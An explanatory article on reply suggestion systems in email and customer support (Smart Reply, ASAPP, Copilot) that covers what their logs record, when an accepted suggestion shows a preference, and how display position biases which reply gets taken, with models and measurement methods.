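# What accepted, edited and ignored reply suggestions reveal about preferences

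## How reply suggestion systems work and what they record

A reply suggestion system takes an incoming message and offers one or more ready-made replies to the person who has to answer it. Email programs offer them to ordinary users, and customer-support firms offer them to operators, the human workers who answer customers' chats and emails. (The industry mostly calls operators "agents", a word that now also means autonomous software.) The person may send a suggestion unchanged, edit it first, or ignore it and write their own reply. Sending and editing both count as acceptance, while writing one's own reply is an override. The software usually records what happened, and since collecting these records takes no extra work, builders use them to compare versions of a system and sometimes to train the next one. How much the records can show about people's preferences depends first on what they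 contain.

### The path of a message

The best-documented early system is Smart Reply, which Google built for its email app Inbox by Gmail. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system in enough detail to follow a single email through it. One of the paper's examples is an email asking whether the recipient can join tomorrow's meeting.

A small neural network first estimates how likely the recipient is to answer from a phone. Google's engineers trained it on past email, using the words of the message and facts about the sender, such as whether the sender is in the recipient's address book and whether the recipient has answered them before. The system looks for replies only if the estimate is above a threshold, which happened for about 11% of messages. The network filtered out newsletters and automatic notices, as well as open-ended questions and sensitive topics,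 for which a short reply would be wrong.

Setting the threshold means weighing the benefit of suggestions that get used against the harm of those that don't. Kannan and colleagues thought it might be better to trigger slightly too often, because an unused suggestion does the reader little harm. Howell, Christian and colleagues (2023), in *The economic trade-offs of large language models*, worked out the economics of the same decision for support chat at LivePerson, the company they work for. They assumed that an operator saves 25 seconds by sending a suggestion unchanged and loses 5 by reading and ignoring one. Leaving aside edits and computing costs, this makes a suggestion worth showing only if operators take more than one in six. Wherever the threshold is set, the log records choices only for messages that trigger suggestions. Inbox offered none for the other 89% of messages, and the messages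 that remain are a skewed sample of what people write to each other.

The meeting email passes the trigger, and a second network scores possible replies. For an original message *o* and a reply *r* made of words $r_1, \dots, r_m$, it computes

$$P(r \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

the probability of each word given the message and the words before it. Training pushed this probability up for replies that people had really written to past emails. The original Smart Reply therefore learned its ranking from people's own correspondence, and taps on suggestions played no part in that training.

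The network could only choose replies from a fixed list. Google built the list from the most frequent anonymised sentences in users' email, grouped them by intent, and had human raters check the groups. Frequency alone was a poor guide because many people write "thanks hon!" but few would want an email program to suggest it.

Clicks came in a year later, by a side door. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the scoring network with a much faster one, which tended to prefer long and very specific replies. They corrected it by adding a term:

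$$S_f(x,y) = S_m(x,y) + \alpha \log P_{LM}(y)$$

Here $S_m$ measures how well reply *y* fits email *x*, $P_{LM}$ is the probability of the reply regardless of the email, and α sets how much weight that probability gets. They tuned α in live experiments using the conversion rate, which is how often users clicked one of the suggestions when the app showed them. With the $P_{LM}$ term, the new system's conversion rate rose from 67% to 88% of the old system's. Users' clicks therefore helped determine how generic everyone's suggestions would be, even though they didn't label any training examples.

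Scoring leaves around 100 candidates, of which the user typically sees three. A last step removes near-duplicates and includes a refusal, so the recipient of the meeting email sees "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Replies shown together in a given order form a suggestion set (a "slate" in technical papers). Users tapped the first reply most often.

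In 2016 Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all replies that Inbox users sent from mobile devices. This figure doesn't directly measure how often people accepted the suggestions they were offered, because it is a share of replies, not of the sets of suggestions shown on screen. According to the same paper, the system produced about 12,900 distinct suggestions each day. People saw only 78% of these and used 31.9%. The rest went unseen because recipients left the email unopened, read it in a web browser, or didn't scroll down far enough. Roughly a third of the distinct suggestions that went unused on a given day had therefore not been rejected, because nobody had seen them.

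### Stock lists, operators' lists and drafts

When suggestions come from a fixed list of short replies, the same reply appears under thousands of different emails, so an analyst can measure how often people choose it and which other suggestions they choose it over. The log doesn't record replies that people would have liked but that weren't on the list. It also doesn't show refusals clearly. There is seldom a button for the null option, "none of these", so people reject the suggestions by typing their own reply. An email user also doesn't have to answer, so an unanswered message may mean that the suggestions were bad, that the user phoned instead, or that they didn't want to reply.

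Support operators have to answer customers, so a missing click is somewhat easier to interpret. Their suggestions usually come from their own company's past conversations. Google sells a support version of its system and asks customers for at least 30,000 past conversations, according to the manual, Google Cloud's *Smart Reply*. The software uses these to compile an allowlist, which managers can review, and operators see only replies on that list. The manual also describes testing the allowlist against fresh transcripts to measure what percentage of operators' real messages it covers, which a click log cannot show.

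The suggestions an operator sees can also change as they type. According to its *Deploying AI Compose API*, ASAPP, another vendor of support software, has its clients request new suggestions after every keystroke, so an operator may see many sets while writing one message. The suggestion they pick therefore depends partly on what they have already typed. The usage report that ASAPP asks for identifies the first set shown and the set the operator chose from, but not the sets shown in between.

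Language models have also made it common to suggest a single long draft. Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, found nearly the same design in the mobile versions of Gmail, Outlook and Superhuman. The user opens a pop-up, can type an instruction, reads the generated reply and presses a button to move it into the draft. In Microsoft's support software, an operator can click once to get a chat response written from the company's own knowledge sources. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Assist release notes*, Google retired its Smart Compose feature for operators in October 2025 and pointed customers to a generative version of Smart Reply.

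A log of drafts can record much more than a log of taps, including the user's instruction and every change made afterwards. But when the system offers only one draft, the log contains no alternatives that the user passed over. Nearly every draft is also a new text, so researchers can't compute an acceptance rate for any particular wording. If users have to ask for a draft, the log covers only people who already wanted help. Zindulka and colleagues note that the pop-up hides the incoming email, so users judge the reply against their memory of it.

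### The log record

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support chat that a parcel has not arrived. The system suggests three replies to the operator, who reads two, picks the second, changes a date and sends it. A complete record of this would have nine parts. Two commercial formats show how many of them are recorded in practice. ASAPP's *Create a MessageSent analytics event* describes a report on each sent message, and Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist* describes feedback on suggested replies in Agent Assist, the support product that includes Smart Reply.

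| Part of the record | In the parcel example | ASAPP | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The chat so far | Conversation and message IDs | ID of the answer record |
| Suggestions shown | Three replies | ID of the set, text of the chosen reply | "Displayed" flag for each reply |
| Order | Refund, tracking link, apology | Position of the chosen reply | No field |
| Choice | The tracking link | Position, or a code for own typing | "Clicked" flag |
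| Edit | A changed date | Number of keystrokes | No field |
| Final text | The message as sent | Through the message ID | No field |
| What the operator read | Two of the three | No field | No field |
| Considered but not shown | Dozens of other replies | No field | No field |
| Later outcome | Whether the parcel turned up | No field | No field |

Joining the record to other data can fill some of the gaps. A company that stores its transcripts can find the final text there, and perhaps the customer's complaint a week later. It is harder to find out whether the operator read a given suggestion. Neither format records this event, called examination, and "displayed" means only that the reply was on the screen. Howell and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming in their cost model that operators read every suggestion carefully. ASAPP's timings provide weak evidence, since an operator who starts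 typing at once has probably not studied three replies. But the timings start when the operator sends their previous message, so they also include the time spent waiting for the customer.

In Google's format, every suggested reply arrives with an identifier. When the client's software displays the reply, it sends Google a request that sets "displayed" to true for that identifier. When the operator clicks the reply, the software sends another request that sets "clicked" to true. The client's own programmers have to build both steps. The two flags are the same whether the operator sends the clicked reply untouched or rewrites all of it first. For conversation summaries, Google does take the submitted text and the times when editing began and ended, so omitting this data for replies is a design decision rather than a technical necessity.

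A more serious problem is that default values can make missing data look like agents' choices. Google Cloud's field reference for Agent Assist sets both flags to false by default. ASAPP replaces any missing number with zero, but zero editing keystrokes also indicates a perfect suggestion. If one client's code omits the line that reports these values, the result can look like many refusals in Google's format and many perfect suggestions in ASAPP's. A smaller problem is that ASAPP counts accepting an automatic phrase completion as one keystroke, the same as typing a single letter.

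The candidates that were never shown also matter, because judging a new system from old records requires knowing how likely the old system was to show each reply. The old system, which chose the suggestions when the records were made, is called the logging policy. Agent Assist attaches a number between 0 and 1 to every suggestion, but Google Cloud's *google.cloud.dialogflow v2.types.SmartReplyAnswer* defines it as confidence that the reply suits the conversation. A reply with a confidence of 0.4 might be shown every time or never, depending on the other candidates.

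### Clicks, ratings and retraining

Implicit feedback is evidence taken from what people do in ordinary use. Google Cloud uses the term only for whether the operator clicked, and contrasts it with explicit feedback, in which the operator marks an answer as fully, partly or not correct. Edits, overrides and timings are also implicit feedback.

Builders like implicit feedback mainly because there is so much of it. Howell and colleagues had nine operators at one retailer judge whether they would use, edit or ignore suggested replies in a test set of 287 conversations, while the retailer's operators were sending about 100,000 messages a month. The ratings took working time and recorded what operators said they would do with a reply, whereas a log records what they did while a customer waited. Ratings, however, can include a reason. A sample record in Microsoft's *Download Copilot transcripts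 and interaction data* has a thumbs-down with the comment "Article is outdated", where a click log would show only that the operator had not clicked.

Microsoft's *Monitor Copilot responses in Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2024) lists the data the product can store about operators: their chats with Copilot, actions such as using a suggested reply, thumbs up or down, and written comments. The product stores this data only if an administrator has turned on a setting. Copilot works just as well with the setting off, but the company then has no history to analyse.

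Vendors also differ in what they do with the data. Microsoft presents its stored data as material for analytics. Google Cloud tells customers, in general terms, that feedback will improve later suggestions. ASAPP, the most specific of the three, asks for a report after every message an operator sends, whether or not a suggestion played any part, so its data include the overrides. It retrains its suggestion model on these reports every week. According to ASAPP's *Learn more about the features and insights of AI Compose*, that model is now a large language model that works as a separate recommender for each operator, learning from that person's sending habits.

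Because the system is retrained weekly, three months of records come from about a dozen logging policies. Each is tuned to individual operators and trained partly on how those operators responded to earlier policies.

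## When an accepted suggestion is evidence of a preference

An operator who accepts a suggested reply was willing to send it. People who train systems on logs usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that she prefers it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied records from the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and interpreted acceptance more modestly, as preferring the suggestion to no suggestion, though even this interpretation assumes a good deal.

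### Four premises

To get from "she accepted it" to "she prefers it", an analyst has to assume that:

1. she read the suggestion;
2. she compared it with the alternatives, including the reply she would have written herself;
3. she chose it for what it said and not to save effort;
4. her wish to say it did not come from the suggestion.

The safest of these assumptions seems to be that the operator read the suggestion, but a busy operator may click after seeing the first few words. An eye tracker could show whether she looked at the rest. A cheaper test would be to plant a wrong detail in a few suggestions and count how many operators correct it. Ordinary logs contain neither kind of evidence. They also omit what the person was doing when the suggestion appeared, which helps predict acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been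 doing when each one appeared. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the labels raised this to 83.6%. The programmers labelled their own past behaviour, so knowing what they had accepted may have influenced some labels. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that acceptance depends heavily on the person's state as well as on the suggestion.

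It is more doubtful that operators compare the suggestions. People often take the first option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. An operator who does this has compared the reply with her own minimum standard and may never have weighed it against the other two. To find out, a company could show the same reply in the same position, sometimes beside better replies and sometimes beside worse ones. If operators are comparing, they should take it less often when the other replies are better. Testing whether they compare it with their own reply is harder, because many won't have composed one yet.

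The fourth assumption can fail because a suggestion can give someone an idea she then adopts as her own. An analyst would need to find out what she meant to say before she saw the suggestion, either by asking her or by withholding suggestions from a random share of messages and comparing what people write with and without them.

The remaining explanation is effort. Clicking takes much less work than typing, so an operator can accept a reply that she likes less than the one she would have written. To rule this out, someone would have to change how much effort typing takes while keeping the suggestions the same, and see whether her choices changed.

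### The price of typing

A simple model makes the problem exact. Let $v_s$ be the value the operator places on the suggestion once she has fixed it, and $v_o$ the value of the reply she would write herself. She takes the suggestion when

$$v_s - c_{\text{read}} - c_{\text{fix}} > v_o - c_{\text{type}},$$

where the three costs are those of reading the suggestion, fixing it and typing her own reply.

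Suppose an operator is answering the customer whose parcel has not arrived. She values her own reply, which would explain the delay and apologise, at 60 seconds of her time, and the suggested tracking link at 45. Typing her own reply would take 30 seconds, while reading the suggestion takes 3 and correcting its date takes 5. The suggestion has a net value of 45 − 8 = 37 and her own reply 60 − 30 = 30, so she sends the tracking link even though she considers it the worse reply. If dictation software halved the time needed to write her own reply, its net value would rise to 45 and she would override the suggestion, without having changed her opinion of either reply.

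Rearranging the inequality gives what the click does establish:

$$v_o - v_s < c_{\text{type}} - c_{\text{read}} - c_{\text{fix}}.$$

The right-hand side is the effort saved, 22 seconds in the first case. Her acceptance shows that the tracking link is less than 22 seconds' worth of effort behind her own reply. It was good enough at that price, and the log doesn't record the price. (Strictly, she has already paid the reading cost by the time she decides, so that cost bears mainly on whether she looks at suggestions in the first place.)

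Choices between suggestions are easier to interpret than choices between a suggestion and a typed reply. If an operator read both the tracking link and the apology and chose the link, the effort of typing her own reply doesn't explain why she preferred one to the other, though differences in the effort of reading and editing them still might. A log can therefore be better evidence of which suggestion she likes best than of whether she likes any of them as much as her own words.

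Mozannar and colleagues use a similar model to decide when Copilot should show a suggestion. Their rule is to hide it if the probability of acceptance is below

$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write after rejecting} - \text{time to edit after accepting}}.$$

If there is no waiting or editing, Howell and colleagues' figures for support chat give the same one-in-six threshold under this rule. But Mozannar and colleagues assume that programmers keep editing until the code works, so a poor suggestion slows them down, whereas a support operator can send the poorer reply and move on to the next customer.

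An analyst may not be able to estimate the time spent checking, editing and writing from the log accurately enough to subtract it. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long programmers spent checking each suggestion, using features of the code, the suggestion and the session. Their best model explained 13% of the variation, little better than guessing the median every time. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict.

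### Evidence on effort

Lu, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-Oriented End-to-End Conversational Models*, report six experiments in which Amazon tested reply suggestions on 613 live customer contacts, all from people who wanted to cancel an order or check on a refund. At every turn the operator saw four suggestions and could send one, edit one, or choose "None of the above" and write a reply. Operators took one of the four for 63.0% to 80.1% of their messages, depending on the model, but took the model's top choice for only 27.1% to 38.8%.

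Those rates are high, and the design probably helped raise them. Amazon had replaced the operator's usual text box with the list of suggestions, so writing a reply took an extra step. In the model, that step adds to the effort of typing.

Accepted replies were also about four to five words shorter than rejected ones, although the gap ranged from one word to seven across the six experiments. Effort could explain this, because a long reply takes longer to check and contains more to fix. Lu and colleagues noticed that operators preferred writing a new message to editing a long suggestion. But short replies also tend to be greetings and holding messages, which are easy to get right, and the models failed most often later in the conversation, when the operator had to propose a solution. The length gap doesn't show whether operators accepted short replies because they took less effort or because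 they were more often right. The operators' comments are more direct evidence about effort. Almost all said that the suggestions saved them time, and some liked not having to type.

The Copilot data support the same conclusion. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, then used it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cutting off each solution at every possible point. When at least one line of the solution was already on the screen, the highest-scoring version stopped within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, a word or a fragment of one. Accepting a token such as "return" reveals little about how the programmer wants the function to end. Copilot tends to offer short suggestions, which may account for part of the result.

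In a more controlled study, *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four emails each, one with no suggestions and the others with one, three or six at a time. The emails were for everyday tasks, such as asking a former colleague for a reference, and the researchers varied which task went with which number of suggestions. A language model offered phrases of up to four words whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second. The researchers counted a suggestion as accepted only if the phrase stayed in the finished email.

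| Suggestions shown | Lists from which people took a phrase | Accepted phrases that people then edited | Time to pick a phrase | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 196 s |
| One | 10% | 26% | 2.4 s | 188 s |
| Three | 15% | 20% | 4.0 s | 209 s |
| Six | 19% | 18% | 5.5 s | 247 s |

The overall acceptance rate was 14.8%, which isn't comparable with Amazon's figures because a new list appeared at nearly every pause and one email could produce dozens. The editing column is more informative. People changed fewer of the phrases they accepted when they had six to choose from than when they had one, presumably because they could find one that already fitted. So accepting a phrase from a list of six is somewhat better evidence that the words suited the writer than accepting a single suggestion, which more often meant that the phrase was close enough to fix.

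Writers took almost a minute longer per email with six suggestions than with one, even though their pay was fixed and they had every reason to hurry. Saving effort therefore can't fully explain what they did. When asked for comments, 22.4% of participants mentioned inspiration and 15.4% mentioned efficiency. This makes effort less of a concern but weakens the fourth assumption, because people who use suggestions for ideas are letting the suggestions shape what they want to say.

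Longer phrases were more likely to be chosen, the opposite of the result in Amazon's trial. Each extra character raised the chance by about 2% in relative terms with three suggestions and 1.3% with six. The two findings are compatible if people choose based on how much effort a suggestion saves. A fourth word takes almost no extra time to read and saves some typing, whereas a third sentence in a support reply adds something else that might be wrong.

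Non-native speakers of English took suggestions from 17% of lists and native speakers from 12%. Three possible explanations would produce the same clicks in the log. The non-native speakers may have liked the phrases more. They may also have accepted phrases they liked no better than native speakers did, because writing in a second language is harder work. Or, as Buschek and colleagues suggest, they may have had more trouble spotting what was wrong with a phrase.

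Keyboard research has measured some of the smaller burdens of using suggestions. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024) estimated how much looking at a suggestion slows people down, based on the delay before their next keystroke, and found about 9 milliseconds for correct suggestions and 50 for incorrect ones. Selecting a suggestion takes more effort. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, Li and Feit (2026) cite gaze-tracking research in which picking a suggested word took up to three times the effort of a normal keystroke, so it is worthwhile only when the rest of the word would take longer to type. People also skip suggestions that are correct. To reproduce the variation in how people use suggestions, Li and Feit had to give each simulated typist a personal preference for using them, separate from any gain in speed.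 Two operators with identical opinions of a reply could therefore have quite different acceptance rates because one likes using suggestions more than the other does.

### Revealed preference and its critics

Economists have argued since the 1930s about inferring preferences from choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who tried in 1938 to base economics on choices alone, without utility, which nobody could observe. Later economists showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of consistent choices and use it to predict choices in new situations.

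The simplest version of the rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is

$$X \succcurlyeq Y \iff \text{for some set } B,\; X \in C(B) \text{ and } Y \in B,$$

where $C(B)$ contains whatever the person chooses from the set $B$. In words, X is at least as good as Y for someone who chooses X from a set that also contains Y. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* adds a test of consistency: if she chooses X when she could have had Y, she shouldn't elsewhere choose Y and leave X when both are available.

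Sensible people can fail this test by changing their choice when another option is added. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend. Similarly, an operator might choose the tracking link over an apology, then switch to the apology when a third suggestion mentions the fraud team, because she now suspects that something is wrong with the order. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to the person's objectives, values or norms.

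A choice can also be misleading evidence of a preference when it rests on a false belief. Beck repeats the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking that it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Similarly, an operator who sends a broken tracking link, believing that it works, has not shown a preference for broken links. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

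The view that preferences are patterns of choice still has defenders, who point out that choices are most of the data economists have and that the view spares economists from taking sides in psychology. Beck replies that economists can keep these advantages while treating preferences as mental states, as long as they define those states by their causal role. For someone who only wants to forecast clicks in an unchanged interface, the dispute makes little difference, since past acceptance is a reasonable guide to future acceptance. It matters once conditions change. The operator with the new dictation software has the same preferences as before, but a forecast based on her old clicks will be wrong.

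### What the options were

AI researchers have a more forgiving version of the theory, which allows for mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence that she preferred a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do. The probability that she chooses option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

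$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}.$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward, meaning how good the result of option $c$ is for her, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best option. A program that observes her choices can combine this formula with Bayes' rule to estimate $r$.

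The parcel example fits this model if the reward includes the effort of typing. The operator can send the tracking link or write her own reply. If these have values of 37 and 30, and $\beta$ is 0.1, she accepts the suggestion about 67% of the time. Dictation raises the value of her own reply to 45, and the acceptance rate drops to 31%. An analyst who left the effort of typing out of the reward would conclude that she had come to like tracking links less.

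The sum in the denominator runs over every option she had, so the analyst has to know which suggestions she read, roughly what she would have written herself and how much effort that would have taken, and what else she could have done, such as issuing a refund or transferring the chat. The options also include every edited version of a suggestion. Jeon and colleagues warn that a set of options nobody observes is easy to get wrong. They also suggest treating the kind of response as a choice in itself. An operator who types a reply from scratch chose not to edit a suggestion, which is further evidence of how much the suggestions differed from what she wanted to say.

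In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when the assumed choice set is wrong. In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then ran simulations in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava, and a program infers what the person cares about. Most errors in the program's assumptions about which options the person had did little harm. Errors did far more harm when the real and assumed sets of options each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was one that only the program thought was available. Average losses were then about nine times those in the next-worst case, and in some runs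 the program inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

An analyst reading reply logs can easily mistake which options were considered. Suppose an operator reads only the first of three suggestions and sends it because that is slightly easier than typing a reply. The analyst assumes that she weighed all three and ignores the option of writing her own reply. If the first suggestion was the worst of the three and another was better than anything she would have written, the analyst will rank the worst suggestion first.

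Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a larger set of options. That is good advice for the operator's own reply, which analysts of reply logs should always include, but poor advice for suggestions she never read. The peanut mistake comes from assuming too many options. The same error produced the bad result in the one simulation where Freedman and colleagues gave the person a realistic blind spot instead of drawing the sets at random.

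## How display order affects which suggestion is taken

An operator can only choose among suggestions she has read, and a suggestion's position on the screen affects whether she reads it. Position may also affect what she thinks of a suggestion after reading it. To learn about preferences from a log, an analyst therefore has to know how much of a suggestion's acceptance rate comes from its position.

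### What position bias is

Let $a_k(x,s)$ be the probability that the operator accepts reply $s$ to message $x$ when the software shows it in position $k$ alongside a fixed set of other replies. Position bias is the change in this probability when $k$ changes. If operators would accept the tracking link 30% of the time in first position and 18% of the time in third, position accounts for 12 percentage points. But an operator answers each message only once, so the log records the outcome for only one position of the link per message.

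Comparing the average acceptance rates of the first and third positions doesn't isolate the effect of display order, because the ranking software filled those positions with different replies. If it puts better replies first, the first position will have the higher rate even when operators read all three with equal care.

If a screen shows only three replies, the reply ranked fourth has an acceptance rate of zero because operators never see it. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and de Rijke (2019), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank*, call this item selection bias and distinguish it from position bias. If position bias means operators read a reply half as often as they should, an analyst can correct for it by counting each acceptance twice. This correction doesn't work for a reply that was never shown, because it has no acceptances to count.

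Trust bias is harder to separate. An operator may read all three replies and still favour the first because she assumes the system lists its best suggestion first. This is also an effect of position, and $a_k$ includes it, but researchers usually use "position bias" only for the effect of unequal reading. An eye tracker can show which replies she looked at, but not whether she trusted the first one more because of its position.

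### Three models of choosing from a set

The simplest model comes from web search, where Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, call it the position-based model. For replies it becomes

$$P(\text{accept} \mid x, s, k) = p_k \, r(x,s),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the operator reads position $k$ (the examination probability) and $r(x,s)$ is the probability that she accepts the reply once she has read it. If operators read the three positions 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, and accept the tracking link 30% of the times they read it, its acceptance rate is 30%, 24% or 15% depending on where it stands. Every other reply loses the same proportion when it moves.

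That makes the model easy to estimate, but the formula leaves out the other replies in the set. Search users can click several results, whereas an operator normally sends one reply, so a good reply in first place makes the others less likely to be chosen.

The cascade model includes this competition. The operator reads from the top and stops at the first reply that satisfies her, so the probability that she takes the reply in position $k$ is

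$$P(\text{accept position } k) = r_k \prod_{j<k} (1 - r_j).$$

Suppose the tracking link is in second place. If the reply above it is a refund offer that satisfies operators half the time, the link's acceptance rate is 0.5 × 30% = 15%. If the reply above it is an apology that satisfies them a tenth of the time, the rate is 0.9 × 30% = 27%. No single examination probability for second place fits both rates. An analyst can therefore choose between the two models by checking whether a reply loses more acceptances below a strong reply than below a weak one.

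Neither model allows for trust. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, work with a third model that does. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a reply suits the message. Let $\epsilon_k^+$ be the probability that an operator accepts a suitable reply after reading it in position $k$, and $\epsilon_k^-$ the probability that she accepts an unsuitable one. Then

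$$P(\text{accept}) = p_k\left[\gamma\,\epsilon_k^+ + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_k^-\right] = \alpha_k \gamma + \beta_k,$$

with slope $\alpha_k = p_k(\epsilon_k^+ - \epsilon_k^-)$ and offset $\beta_k = p_k \epsilon_k^-$. The offset is the acceptance rate that a useless reply gets just for being in that position.

Suppose operators always read the first position and accept 90% of the suitable replies there and 30% of the unsuitable ones. They read the third position half the time, and when they do, they accept 80% of the suitable replies and 10% of the unsuitable ones. A reply that suits half of all messages is then accepted 60% of the time in first position and 22.5% in third. A reply that never suits is accepted 30% of the time in first position and 5% in third. Operators read the third position 50% as often as the first, but an analyst using the position-based model would estimate 38% from the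 reply that suits half of all messages and 17% from the one that never suits.

If the slope and offset are known, subtracting $\beta_k$ from the acceptance rate and dividing by $\alpha_k$ gives $\gamma$. But as Vardasbi and colleagues point out, estimating them accurately usually requires knowing which items were suitable, which is what the analyst wants to learn. They avoid this problem by grouping items that people were equally likely to have read and sorting each group's click rates into a high cluster and a low one. The clusters separate only if each item has appeared many times for the same query. The method might therefore work for stock replies to common questions, but not for drafts that a language model writes new each time.

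### Smart Reply's 45, 35 and 20

Kannan and colleagues report that 45% of the Smart Reply suggestions people used were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third. These figures cannot be read as a measurement of position bias because of the way Google filled the positions.

The software removed near-duplicates and otherwise showed the replies in order of score, starting with the highest. If it added a refusal, the refusal came third. When people reply about tomorrow's meeting, whether they take the refusal probably depends on whether they can come, not on its position. The third position's share of accepted suggestions therefore depends partly on how often people want to say no.

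People used the second position 0.78 times as often as the first, and the third 0.44 times as often as the first. In the position-based model, each of these ratios is a ratio of how often people read the replies multiplied by a ratio of how good the replies were, which leaves four unknowns and two equations. Quality could explain all of the difference in use if people read all three replies equally often, and reading could explain all of it if the replies were equally good. People could even have read the third reply more often than the first, provided that refusals suited few enough emails.

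The cascade model could also produce this split. If each of the three replies would satisfy a reader 30% of the time, the model gives shares of 46%, 32% and 22%, very close to the real ones. The 30% is invented, so the match isn't evidence that Smart Reply's users behaved this way, but it does show that the split could arise even if the three replies were equally good.

The split also leaves out every set from which nobody chose a suggestion, so, like the 10% figure for mobile replies, it isn't an acceptance rate.

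Kannan and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the split. Because the third position usually held a different kind of reply, they took its 20% as a sign that variety was crucial. Here too the comparison is missing, since an ordinary third reply might have earned the same share in the same place. (They had better evidence for variety from a live test in which they switched it off.)

Position bias is harder to correct when the ranker is good. According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025), researchers have usually tested their corrections on logs from weak rankers, where they can treat an item's quality as independent of its position. Commercial systems often rank well, so better items tend to appear higher, and corrections that ignore this can make the next ranker worse.

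### How to measure the effect

To separate position from quality, someone has to arrange for replies to appear in different positions for reasons unrelated to how good they are.

The most direct way to measure the effect of position is to shuffle each set of replies at random. Every position then holds equally good replies on average, so in the position-based model the acceptance rate at position $k$ is a constant times $p_k$, the probability that the user examines that position, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) shows. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018), Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues delivered ten million recommendations of related articles, choosing at random whether to shuffle each list. They found a strong relationship between an article's rank and whether people clicked it.

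Shuffling gives some users a worse order than the system could have given them. In web search, it can put the best result at the bottom of the page. Three reply buttons all stay in view and have only six possible orders, so shuffling them should do less harm. But operators who see shuffled sets for weeks may learn that the first reply is no better than the others, and their trust in it, which the company wanted to measure, would fade during the experiment. Shuffling only a small random share of messages would reduce this risk.

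Swapping two positions disturbs less. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, took the top search result and, at random, either left it where it was or exchanged it with a lower one. The top results that moved were as good on average as those that stayed, so quality cancels out:

$$\frac{p_k}{p_1} = \frac{\text{click rate of top results moved to position } k}{\text{click rate of top results left in place}}.$$

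Suppose operators accept top replies 24% of the time in first place and 15.6% of the time after a swap into third. The ratio, 0.65, estimates how often operators read the third position relative to the first. The analyst can't tell from swaps how often operators read the first position, but the relative rates are enough for ranking. When an analyst uses examination probabilities (the chance that an operator reads each position) as weights, multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

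Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran their swaps for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, moving the top result to a random rank between 1 and 21. They estimated that people examined the least-read rank about 12% as often as the first. Because the swap data were noisy, they blended each ratio with the ordinary click rate at that rank. Ordinary click rates also reflect the poorer quality of low-ranked results, so the blending probably made the drop in attention look steeper than it was.

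A company may already have the data it needs without running an experiment. If one version of its ranker would have put the tracking link first for a given message and another would have put it third, the choice of ranker determined the link's position, much as a coin toss does in a swap. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to collect such cases from old logs, even if no message occurs twice. For each logged choice, the analyst works out where every past ranker would have placed the same item, then adjusts for how many messages each ranker handled. The company therefore needs to have kept its old rankers, or at least their rankings.

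The method also requires that the kind of message and the person answering it didn't depend on which ranker was running. Assigning messages to rankers at random satisfies this. A series of weekly updates to the ranker satisfies it only if customers' questions and operators' habits stayed much the same. If support software learns a separate ranking for each operator, a difference between rankers may really be a difference between operators, unless the company also varies the ranker at random for the same operator.

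*Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) describes a similar approach at eBay that used items shown at different ranks for the same query. It reports separate estimates of position bias for the website and for mobile devices. Reply suggestions would also need separate estimates, since three buttons that fit side by side on a monitor may not fit that way on a phone.

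### Evidence from search and autocomplete

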